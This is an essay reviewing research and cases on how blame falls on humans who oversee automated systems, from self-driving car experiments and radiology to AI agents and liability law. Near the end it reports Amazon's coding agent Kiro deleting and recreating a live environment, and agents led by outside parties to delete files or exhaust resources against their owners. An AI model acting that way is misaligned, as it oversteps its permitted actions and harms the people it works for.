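Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) report five studies in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver watches and can override the primary driver. Either can be a human or a machine. In one version, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver is at fault. In the other, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to step in, so both are at fault. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

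When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, by about 64 points in the first study. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more in every study, but by very different amounts.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra points for the human |
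|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people, representative of the US population | Mock news article | 2.6 |

Studies 4 and 5 had the same design, so the drop from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably comes from differences between the participants. The online workers in the first three studies had a median age of 32 or 33, compared with 49 in the national sample. In the national sample, the human scored about 69 and the machine or its maker about 67. This gap is very small but probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 4.3 points.

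Awad and Levine conclude that juries might be too lenient with carmakers and that federal rules may be needed instead. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries because people blamed crashes on drivers' errors. It took regulation to introduce the idea of crashworthiness. Federal rules may well be sensible, but a gap of under three points is weak support for them.

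Their better evidence is that a machine gets less blame when a human shares the driving. In the first study, a machine that was the primary driver scored 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it did the same thing in both stories. In the second, a fully automated car scored about 76, compared with 60 for a machine with a human backup and 49 for a machine backing up a human. If the same behaviour deserves the same blame, people blamed the machine too little when a human shared the driving or too much when no human did. However, when no human is driving, every mistake can be traced to the manufacturer, so people might reasonably hold the manufacturer more responsible.

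Low expectations of the machine don't seem to explain the result. Participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent before and after reading about the crash, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

### Experiments in which people blame the machine more

In 2021 Peng Liu, of Tianjin University, and a co-author named Du published contrary results. Participants read about hypothetical crashes of partly automated cars, caused by either the automation or the human driver. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a human driver who caused the same crash. They also thought the victim of the automation-caused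 crash should get more compensation, and judged that crash more severe, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu and Du call this "blame attribution asymmetry".

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Du compared separate crashes, each with one party at fault, while Awad and Levine's main result is about crashes in which both parties were at fault. Someone could judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a human's and still put more blame on the human who was supposed to be watching when both make a mistake.

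Later work by Liu's group supports this explanation. In *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023) used public comments and an experiment to study crashes like the one in Tempe, in which a distracted test driver and a faulty system both contribute. People held both the test driver and the manufacturer responsible, but the driver more so. Because the driver's distraction was a fault in its own right, this result doesn't isolate the effect of being human as clearly as Awad and Levine's stories do.

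Some of the disagreement remains, because Awad and Levine found no reliable difference even when only one driver was at fault. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants each read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. They blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, and blamed both more when the situation was simple. The results may differ because blame in Awad and Levine's single-mistake story was already near the top of the scale, which left little room for either driver to score higher. In that story, a driver who overrides a safe course and kills a pedestrian scored about 83 if it was a machine and 85 if it was a human.

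Liu and Du suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings than crashes caused by humans, and that these feelings increase blame. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because in *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 participants, people reacted more negatively to errors by humans than to errors by AI, whether the errors were minor or serious.

### Blame for crashes the driver could hardly avoid

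Blaming two parties equally for the same mistake is a poor standard if one had much less chance of avoiding it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) used the standard that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, which is closer to Elish's complaint.

The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it suddenly prompts her to take over. She fails to do so, and the car crashes. In one story, Robyn had been paying full attention. In the other four, she had been distracted for a short or a long time, either by choice (for example, reading news on the car's screen) or because her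 mind had wandered.

Participants understood that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they held her slightly more responsible when she was distracted and did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. Whether she had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below Robyn's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below hers.

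Blaming a driver who decides to read the news seems fair, because she has reduced her own ability to respond, much as a drunk driver has. The other stories are better evidence that participants over-blame drivers. They treated mind-wandering like a choice, though nobody decides to let their mind wander and long spells of monitoring make it likely. They also gave Robyn most of the responsibility even when she had been watching the road throughout and still could not respond in time.

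Even so, Beckers and colleagues never told participants outright that Robyn couldn't have avoided the crash. They inferred this from research on how people take over from automation, which the participants did not see. The participants were also young, with a median age of 25, and most had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. People who have had to take over suddenly might be more forgiving.

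Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, tested the role of control more directly and found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the machine has a manual mode, even when the human was unable to use it or had no time to. A manual mode seems to make it easier to imagine the human preventing the accident and to see the human as having caused it. People still preferred to have one, even when the AI performed better and the manual mode cost extra. The experiment suggests that giving drivers token control would shift blame onto them, though it doesn't show that any designer acts on the incentive described in the Quartz essay.

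People respond to large differences in control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) found in *Human and machine drivers* that people hold the human less responsible as the car becomes more automated, partly because they think the human has less control. People seem to care a good deal about whether the operator had some way to step in, and much less about whether it was effective.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, with fatal results, and rated the system, a nurse, the hospital's IT staff and its board. In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise each decision (in the loop), could intervene if necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the first two cases, although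 policy debates emphasise the difference between them. Blame changed greatly only when the nurse was out of the loop.

A second experiment, with 520 people, also varied the quality of the system's design. In some stories the system didn't respond to what mattered to its users, and its behaviour couldn't be traced to anyone who understood it. In those stories, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse any less. This differs from Elish's account, in which blaming the operator protects everyone else. The effects were modest, with the design explaining about 2 to 3% of the variation in ratings.

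### When the AI takes the blame

People sometimes blame a machine for what they would otherwise blame on a person. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had participants text a stranger through either an ordinary messaging app or Google Allo, which suggested short replies that users could send with one tap. The stranger worked for the researchers and made sure that some conversations ended in agreement and others did not. Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication* gives the sample as 113 students, or fewer than 30 for each combination of app and outcome.

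When a conversation in the app with suggested replies failed, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to their partner. They also trusted their partner more when the AI was present. When the conversation succeeded, they did not seem to think the AI had played much of a part.

In this experiment, unlike most of the others, the researchers knew why each conversation had failed, because their confederate had made it fail on purpose. The AI had at most suggested a few phrases, so participants who blamed it were probably excusing the person who deserved the blame. Hohenstein and Jung think the effect could help people repair working relationships. It could also help someone avoid responsibility for what they wrote, which is close to Nissenbaum's worry about people blaming the computer.

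The AI's role may explain why blame moved in the opposite direction from the driving studies. A driver has a duty to supervise the car, but nobody in a chat has a duty to supervise the replies an AI suggests to the other person. The participants were also judging someone they had just been talking to, over a disagreement that harmed nobody, so they may have been glad of an excuse not to think badly of that person.

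People assign some responsibility to an AI in a car too. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), participants rated how responsible a human driver and an AI assistant were for the outcome of a drive. After a crash, they rated the driver 143 points higher than the assistant if the assistant had been switched off, but 68 points higher if it had been active. When the driver and the active assistant avoided a crash, however, participants rated them about equally responsible.

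### Mock jurors and radiologists

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment closer to a court trial. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown, and colleagues asked members of the public to decide whether a radiologist was liable for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in the other. AZmed, a radiology AI company, gives the sample as 1,334 US adults and reports some of the exact percentages.

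| What participants learned about the AI | Found the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About a third |
| The AI found it | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings were false alarms | 48.8% |

The second row is closest to a moral crumple zone, because the human and the machine made the same mistake. Participants judged the radiologist no more harshly than when there was no AI, and possibly a little less harshly. They were harsher when the AI was right. In the chest case, also, 78.7% found the radiologist liable when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with 63.5% when it had not.

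It is reasonable to blame a radiologist somewhat more for overruling a correct warning, since the warning gave them more reason to look again. How much more depends on how reliable the AI's warnings are. The penalty disappeared when participants learned that half of the warnings were false alarms, so they seem to have imposed it because they assumed the AI was seldom wrong. Bernstein thinks people often treat AI as magic. A lawyer defending a radiologist would therefore want the jury to hear the AI's error rates.

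Bernstein's group used the same hypothetical case in a follow-up published in 2026, according to Penn State. Nearly 75% of the mock jurors found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment. The figure was 53% for a radiologist who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist missed the abnormality in both versions, so participants evidently gave credit for care. The researchers do not know whether a second reading would help the radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict what happens in real cases.

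A co-author, Grayson Baird, pointed out that this encourages radiologists to agree with the AI, because disagreeing and being wrong will count against them. A radiologist who always agreed would be safer in court but would add nothing to the AI's judgment.

### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much a human adds. They start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible actions z have probabilities p(z), then the entropy of the action Z is

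H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

An action that is always the same has an entropy of zero, and a choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of one bit. The human's share of responsibility is the fraction of this uncertainty that remains once an observer knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

If the automation gives a signal Y and the human then chooses the action X, this becomes

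Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

The share is 0 if the signal completely determines what the human does, and 1 if the human's actions are independent of it. The table gives the share for an automated system that recommends two actions equally often and an operator who is equally likely to follow either recommendation.

| How often the operator follows the recommendation | Operator's share |
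|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

An operator who departs from the automation one time in ten has almost half the responsibility by this measure. The formula measures how far a person's actions depend on the machine but not whether the person acts well, and the last two rows show this limit. Someone who ignores the recommendation and flips a coin gets full responsibility, while someone who always does the opposite of the recommendation gets none, because their actions are still perfectly predictable from it.

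The share is also an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer assume that the system's behaviour is stable and that the human knows how reliable the automation is, and they leave out time pressure. The model therefore suits routine work better than a sudden handoff like the one on Flight 447. They conclude more generally that a person can hold an important position in a system but have very little influence on what it does.

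### An operator with a share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors on 30 milk tanks signal when a tank is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor signal "empty" when the tank still holds milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

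Each tank empties 4.8 times a day on average, so the operators deal with about 144 alerts a day, of which only about one in 3,900 is false. They can sometimes remember when they last filled a tank, and estimated that their own judgment was right 90% of the time. Even if an operator believes the tank is full when an alert arrives, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty, because false alerts are so rare. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750. The expected loss is therefore about 11 shekels for pressing the button and about 748 for checking.

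The best policy is to obey every alert. The sensor then determines everything the operator does, so H(X | Y) and the operator's share are both zero. A share of zero means that the operator added nothing to what the sensor had already determined. The operator is still causally responsible in the ordinary sense, having pressed the button that ruined the milk.

The researchers then asked five people at the factory about an operator who obeyed a false alert and lost 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. A production worker held the operator highly responsible, and the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held the operator fully responsible. These three were more lenient in a second story, where the loss was smaller and the tank had been filled longer ago. In a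 third story, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Three of the five held the operator responsible for the delay.

The supervisor argued that the operator in the first story should have called the supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. Calling would have been much easier than climbing the tank, and the calculation doesn't include that option. But with 144 alerts a day, the operator would have needed some reason to call about this one.

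Five people are too few to show how managers in general think, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The operator who answered also had an obvious interest in leniency. The case is still a clear example of a gap between judged and calculated responsibility, because the researchers worked out the best available action before asking who was to blame. The gap amounts to over-blaming only if someone who follows the best policy deserves little blame when it fails. That seems right for an operator who had no reason to doubt the alert. It would be less convincing for one who knew the sensor was broken, though that operator's calculated share of responsibility would also be zero if they always obeyed the alert.

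### How responsible overseers feel

In earlier laboratory work, Douer and Meyer found that people attribute more responsibility to someone else than to themselves in the same situation. Operators may therefore feel less responsible than others judge them to be, and the system's design may also affect how responsible they feel.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action always remained available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

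Participants with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than the others. They also felt they had understood less and had done less to cause the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants' views of the developer's responsibility did not change significantly. Faas and colleagues say in the abstract that views of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but they report a small difference in the results.

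When participants had only one available action, how responsible they felt agrees fairly well with the share of responsibility the ResQu model would assign them. They did almost exactly what the AI had decided, so that share would be close to zero. They could have refused, but participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. The agreement is weaker in the other groups, because participants who had a choice felt more responsible even though nobody could have prevented the final crash.

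In this task, the restriction improved decisions only when it left the overseers a single action, which raises the question of why a human was there at all. A designer could easily restore the feeling of responsibility by adding a second option that nobody should choose. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as human oversight under the European Union's AI Act. If the experiments on manual modes are a guide, the second option would also lead other people to blame the overseer more.

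## The idea in medicine, the military and office work, 2019 to 2026

Elish's main cases involved people at control panels. Since 2019 other writers have applied the idea to doctors, soldiers, civil servants and bank staff, most of whom do not operate a machine as a pilot does. They receive a recommendation or decision from software and have to act on it or explain it to someone else. Writers in each field kept the claim that the nearest human takes the blame, but gave a different account of what the blame consists of or how the person came to be in that position.

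### Clinicians as liability sinks

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues apply the idea only to legal liability. They use "liability sink" to mean a clinician who is unfairly held legally liable for an AI system's errors despite having limited control over them. Their claim is easier to check than Elish's claim about public perceptions, because court judgments record who was liable.

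Usually, the software makes a recommendation and the clinician decides what to do. If the patient is harmed, the clinician is the easiest party to sue. A doctor's duty of care to a patient is undisputed, courts are used to comparing a doctor's conduct with that of other doctors, and the medical notes record who made the decision. To sue the developer, the patient generally has to show that the software was defective, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The developer can also point out that a qualified doctor stood between its software and the patient, much as Bendix benefited from the people who had built and pressed the compass button.

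The clinician can accept or reject a recommendation but usually has no say in which system the hospital buys, what data the developer trained it on, or how readily it raises an alarm. Deciding whether to reject a recommendation also takes time. Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients a day, the software is wrong about 2% of them, and forming an independent opinion takes an extra five minutes per patient. Checking every recommendation would take two and a half hours and catch at most 0.6 errors a day on average. A hospital that bought the software to save time is unlikely to set aside those hours. According to *Aligning incentives*, many hospitals also put the AI's output on an already crowded records screen, which may leave clinicians with less attention for judging it.

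Some clinicians expect to take the blame when AI is involved in a patient's care. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Other physicians in that study thought their institution or the developer might be liable. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians feared that patients' families could sue them for ignoring a risk score or responding too slowly. They could not be blamed for this without the model, because there would be no score to act on. One clinician imagined being off sick while a patient's score rose.

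Disagreeing with the software also carries risk. *Barriers and Enablers for Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Tool*, a study of heart-failure care, leaves open who is responsible when a clinician overrules the system and the patient is harmed. The mock jurors in Bernstein's radiology experiment were harsher on a doctor who had missed what the AI found. But these studies record clinicians' fears and volunteers' judgments, and real courts may decide differently.

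One objection is that clinicians seldom pay, because vicarious liability usually makes their employer pay for their negligence. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* replies that a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally, and that developers have little reason to improve a product beyond what is profitable if nobody can hold them liable for its errors. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker where hospitals pay. A hospital that keeps losing lawsuits over a product can stop buying it or demand that the developer share the cost, provided the hospital can tell that the product was the problem.

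Clinicians also have more authority than the word "sink" suggests. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed six American physicians who used such systems and found that they kept both the final decision and the accountability for it. One radiologist called the human "still the gold standard". He wanted a warning when a scan differed from the software's training data or when the thickness of the image slices made the software less reliable. Such warnings would let doctors check only the doubtful cases, making their power to reject a recommendation much more useful.

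### Moral injury and the Kunduz strike

Military writers are concerned with harm to the operator other than legal penalties. Devitt (2022) builds on the political scientist Neta Crawford's observation that armed forces tend to blame disproportionate civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. Crawford thinks this overlooks deaths that result from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whom a military puts in an untenable position, for example by surrounding them with software that nudges or coerces them into agreeing with it.

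Devitt also holds that blame depends on knowledge and control, so someone whose information is wrong is not to blame unless they kept themselves from being properly informed. Devitt expects the public to want such people punished anyway, while those who built and deployed the system largely escape punishment.

The operators may also blame themselves. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. An inquiry that clears an operator may not relieve this distress, so dividing blame fairly afterwards is not enough to protect them. Devitt also warns of the opposite danger, that operators may become detached from decisions they feel the machine has made. Detachment would spare them distress but could lead to civilian deaths, because a detached operator is less likely to question a target.

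Devitt proposes that researchers ask operators how responsible they felt at each point in a decision, and that armed forces treat AI as a workplace hazard. The second proposal has a practical advantage because an employer's health and safety duties apply before anyone has been hurt, so armed forces would have to examine the operator's position in advance.

Writers cite the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as a fatal decision made on bad information. On 3 October 2015 a gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Its crew had meant to attack a different building. According to the US military's investigation, they had taken off early, before they had been fully briefed or the list of protected sites had been loaded, and some of their communications equipment had failed. After the aircraft moved away from a suspected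 missile, its targeting system directed them to an open field. They then looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received from the ground, and chose the hospital.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. The case supports Devitt's point about how much operators depend on their equipment, but it is poor evidence that the nearest human takes all the blame. The military disciplined people well beyond the aircraft's crew, and the charity complained that the punishments were too light. No AI chose the target. An AI system might have matched the coordinates against the list of protected sites, or it might have identified the wrong building with more confidence.

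Newer systems give operators still less direct control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves while a person supervises them through a combined display. Software filters and ranks what the operator sees. Some designs also estimate the operator's mental workload, for instance from brain signals, and take over tasks when it gets too high. Longo warns that the operator will tend to get the blame unless the organisation assigns accountability to specific roles beforehand. He also describes how a principle such as human control can be reduced to a prompt on a screen, leaving the operator formally responsible but with no practical chance to object.

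The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that debates like these have become too technical. She thinks "responsible AI" has come to mean compliance with the law of war, although a lawful act can still be unethical. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which whoever uses force must answer to those it affects as human beings, not as data points. She wants governments to consider whether what they are building makes the future more violent. That question comes before any question about operators, because even a perfectly fair division of blame would not save anyone from an attack. Questions about operators still matter, because armed forces already use these systems and their operators need protection whatever governments build next.

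### Rules that require human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human overseer, who then gets the blame when the system fails.

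Elish's crumple zones mostly form without anyone planning them, whereas an oversight rule creates one deliberately, usually with good intentions. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. This would be slow, and a strict version might block a flawed system that was still better than the officials it replaced. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, since an agency can measure how often its staff catch errors planted as a test.

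In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price traced much of the difficulty to vagueness about what the human is for. They distinguished nine roles. A human may be there to correct errors, keep things running in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of the person it affects, or slow the process down. A human may also be there to take responsibility, signal that someone is in charge, help people deal with the system, or preserve a job. Correcting errors takes expertise and time, but a person can take responsibility with neither, so a law that does not specify a role can easily produce an overseer who can do nothing except take the blame.

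Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific than most of the rules Green reviewed. It covers high-risk systems, including many that help decide on welfare benefits, job applications and loans. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the terms of *Humans in the Loop*, the overseers' role is mainly to correct errors and deal with emergencies.

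On paper, this answers much of Elish's complaint about limited control. But Article 14 does not require a trial showing that overseers catch the system's mistakes, and a stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know something is wrong. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match separately. If each misses a fifth of the false matches independently, together they miss only one in 25. But the second person adds little if both trust the system for the same reason, because they will tend to miss the same false matches.

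### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Many office workers cannot override the AI systems they work with. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people and distinguished three roles that AI systems played in their work.

| Role of the AI | Who was interviewed | What the AI does | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 physicians | Suggests or flags | Decide, and answer for the decision |
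| Arbiter | 5 bank staff | Approves or refuses loans | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | 5 people in shops, recruitment, marketing and logistics | Allocates work or sets the default choice | Comply, or justify not complying |

The bank staff were in the weakest position. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one said of loans the system approved or refused. Another had seen two customers in very similar situations get different answers, and could only apologise. Some thought the system had judged too harshly the bankruptcies they knew had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but they had little means of recording this or changing the result. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry".

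Accountability here means having to explain a decision, which is milder than guilt or liability. A bank clerk absorbs a customer's anger even though the customer may know that the clerk did not make the decision. Because staff deal with the complaints, the bank hears less about a bad system.

Workers whose AI acted as a manager had a different problem. A recruiting director said that once the software had made a recommendation, any other choice "feels like the decision that needs defending". As with radiologists who overrule an AI, only disagreement draws scrutiny, so most people will agree with the software most of the time and then be responsible for the result.

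Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The examples of each AI role also came almost entirely from one sector, so differences between banks and hospitals may explain some of the apparent effect of the AI's role. A longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, summarised in SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), found that workers had the same duty to defend the AI's decisions. Where workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, that duty tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

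### AI agents and the Amazon outage

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as editing code, moving files or sending messages. A person may approve the goal and never see most of the steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, 18% of its runs will contain at least one mistake. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility over the steps of such a workflow.

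Tracing what happened is even harder when several agents work together. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrating agent that assigns tasks but has little access to the other agents' reasoning, while the agents that carry out the tasks lack the wider context. In some of the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), other parties led agents to delete files or exhaust computing resources against their owner's interests. The paper leaves open whether the owner, the person who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be held responsible for the damage.

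*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of companies that sell coding agents. It found that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent and hold the user responsible for the output, however much the agent did alone. Such terms are partly fair, since the user chose the task and the seller can't supervise every customer, but they take no account of how much the user could have foreseen. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) found the structure of a moral crumple zone in the documentation of software projects that use agents.

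In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader access permissions than intended, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

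Both accounts can be true. An engineer may have had too much access, and the agent may have used it to do something that no sensible engineer would have done. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the damage. Its claim that the AI's involvement was a coincidence is less convincing, because a company gives an agent access so that it will choose actions for itself. Calling the incident "user error" also leaves out whoever set up the permissions and whoever encouraged engineers to use the tool. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

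Amazon is not reported to have publicly named or punished an engineer, and it afterwards required a second person to review changes to live systems. It therefore treated the interruption as a weakness in the system, even though the public statement attributed it to a user. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents come from how people, software and incentives interact, and that much current work on AI safety shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and users. Their argument suggests that the review requirement would matter more than the public statement.

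Some writers on agents use Elish's term for something close to its opposite. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a moral crumple zone forms when regulations describe agents as deciding or understanding, so that accountability falls on the agent, which can't bear it. Under the paper's proposal, the humans who configure an agent would be entirely responsible for it. This would stop companies from blaming their software, but it would bring back the problem Elish described if the person who configured the agent was an engineer following instructions.

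### What the new liability rules change

In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It called this argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The abstract of *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability*, a 2026 talk at the Software Architecture Gathering conference, presents this as a rule for companies that deploy AI. But the law also covers developers, and it could cover a doctor or a self-employed accountant who uses a chatbot.

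AB 316 stops developers from blaming the AI in a Californian court, but leaves them other defences. They can still argue, for example, that a clinician was at fault for not noticing the error. The law therefore addresses Nissenbaum's worry that people will blame the computer, but does little about Elish's worry that they will blame the operator.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to the third party. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

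This last rule could give injured patients much less reason to sue clinicians. A patient injured by defective software and a careless doctor could claim the full amount from the manufacturer, who might then try to recover some of it from the hospital. But an AI system that is wrong 2% of the time is not necessarily defective if people are not entitled to expect better. Elish and Hwang had wanted strict liability to cover systems that work as designed but surprise their users. The directive covers those cases only if the court regards the surprise as a defect. It also covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a customer unfairly refused a loan by a bank's software could not use it to claim compensation for the refusal.

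In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. A model may pass through several companies before it causes harm, and each can argue that another was better placed to prevent the harm.

### The case for naming one accountable person

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 21 agreed, five disagreed and three were neutral, according to SmarterArticles. Elizabeth Renieris and her co-authors, who ran the exercise, recommended that companies name a human accountable for every decision. They also recommended governing "the system, not the agent", so that developers and the companies deploying agents share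 the responsibility. The consulting firm Bain wants companies to trace each action to the person who authorised it, and to keep a central register of every agent's owner, permissions and degree of autonomy.

The main argument for naming someone is that people take less care when responsibility is vague. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI system as an employee, the managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned nine percentage points less accountability to individuals and eight points more to the AI. This is better evidence than a panel's opinion, but the study tested how a company describes its AI and did not test the effect of naming one responsible person. A named owner also gives customers and injured people someone to ask, and staff someone who can order an agent stopped.

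The argument against naming a responsible person is that it is easy to name someone without giving them any power. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives four tests for whether a role is fair to the person in it. The duties must be clear, suit the context, be achievable for that person with the support available, and not conflict with their other duties. Expecting someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly is given as an example of an unachievable duty.

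Supervising a large group of agents action by action fails the same test. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, estimates from experience that the limit is perhaps fewer than ten agents. Even that seems generous, because if each of ten agents acts every 30 seconds, the supervisor has three seconds to judge each action. Nobody can fairly be held accountable for every decision at that pace. A person could be accountable for slower decisions, such as what an agent may access or change without permission, how much damage it could do before anyone noticed, and whether the company should use it at all.

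The accountable person therefore needs to be someone who makes those decisions. London Business School's *Who's in charge?* mentions that overseers need time, authority and understanding to stop an AI system. The accountable person would also need the power to refuse or delay a deployment, change the agent's permissions, and read records that the agent can't edit. In a case like Amazon's, an engineer who runs the tool for an afternoon would have few of these powers, while the head of the affected service might have all of them.

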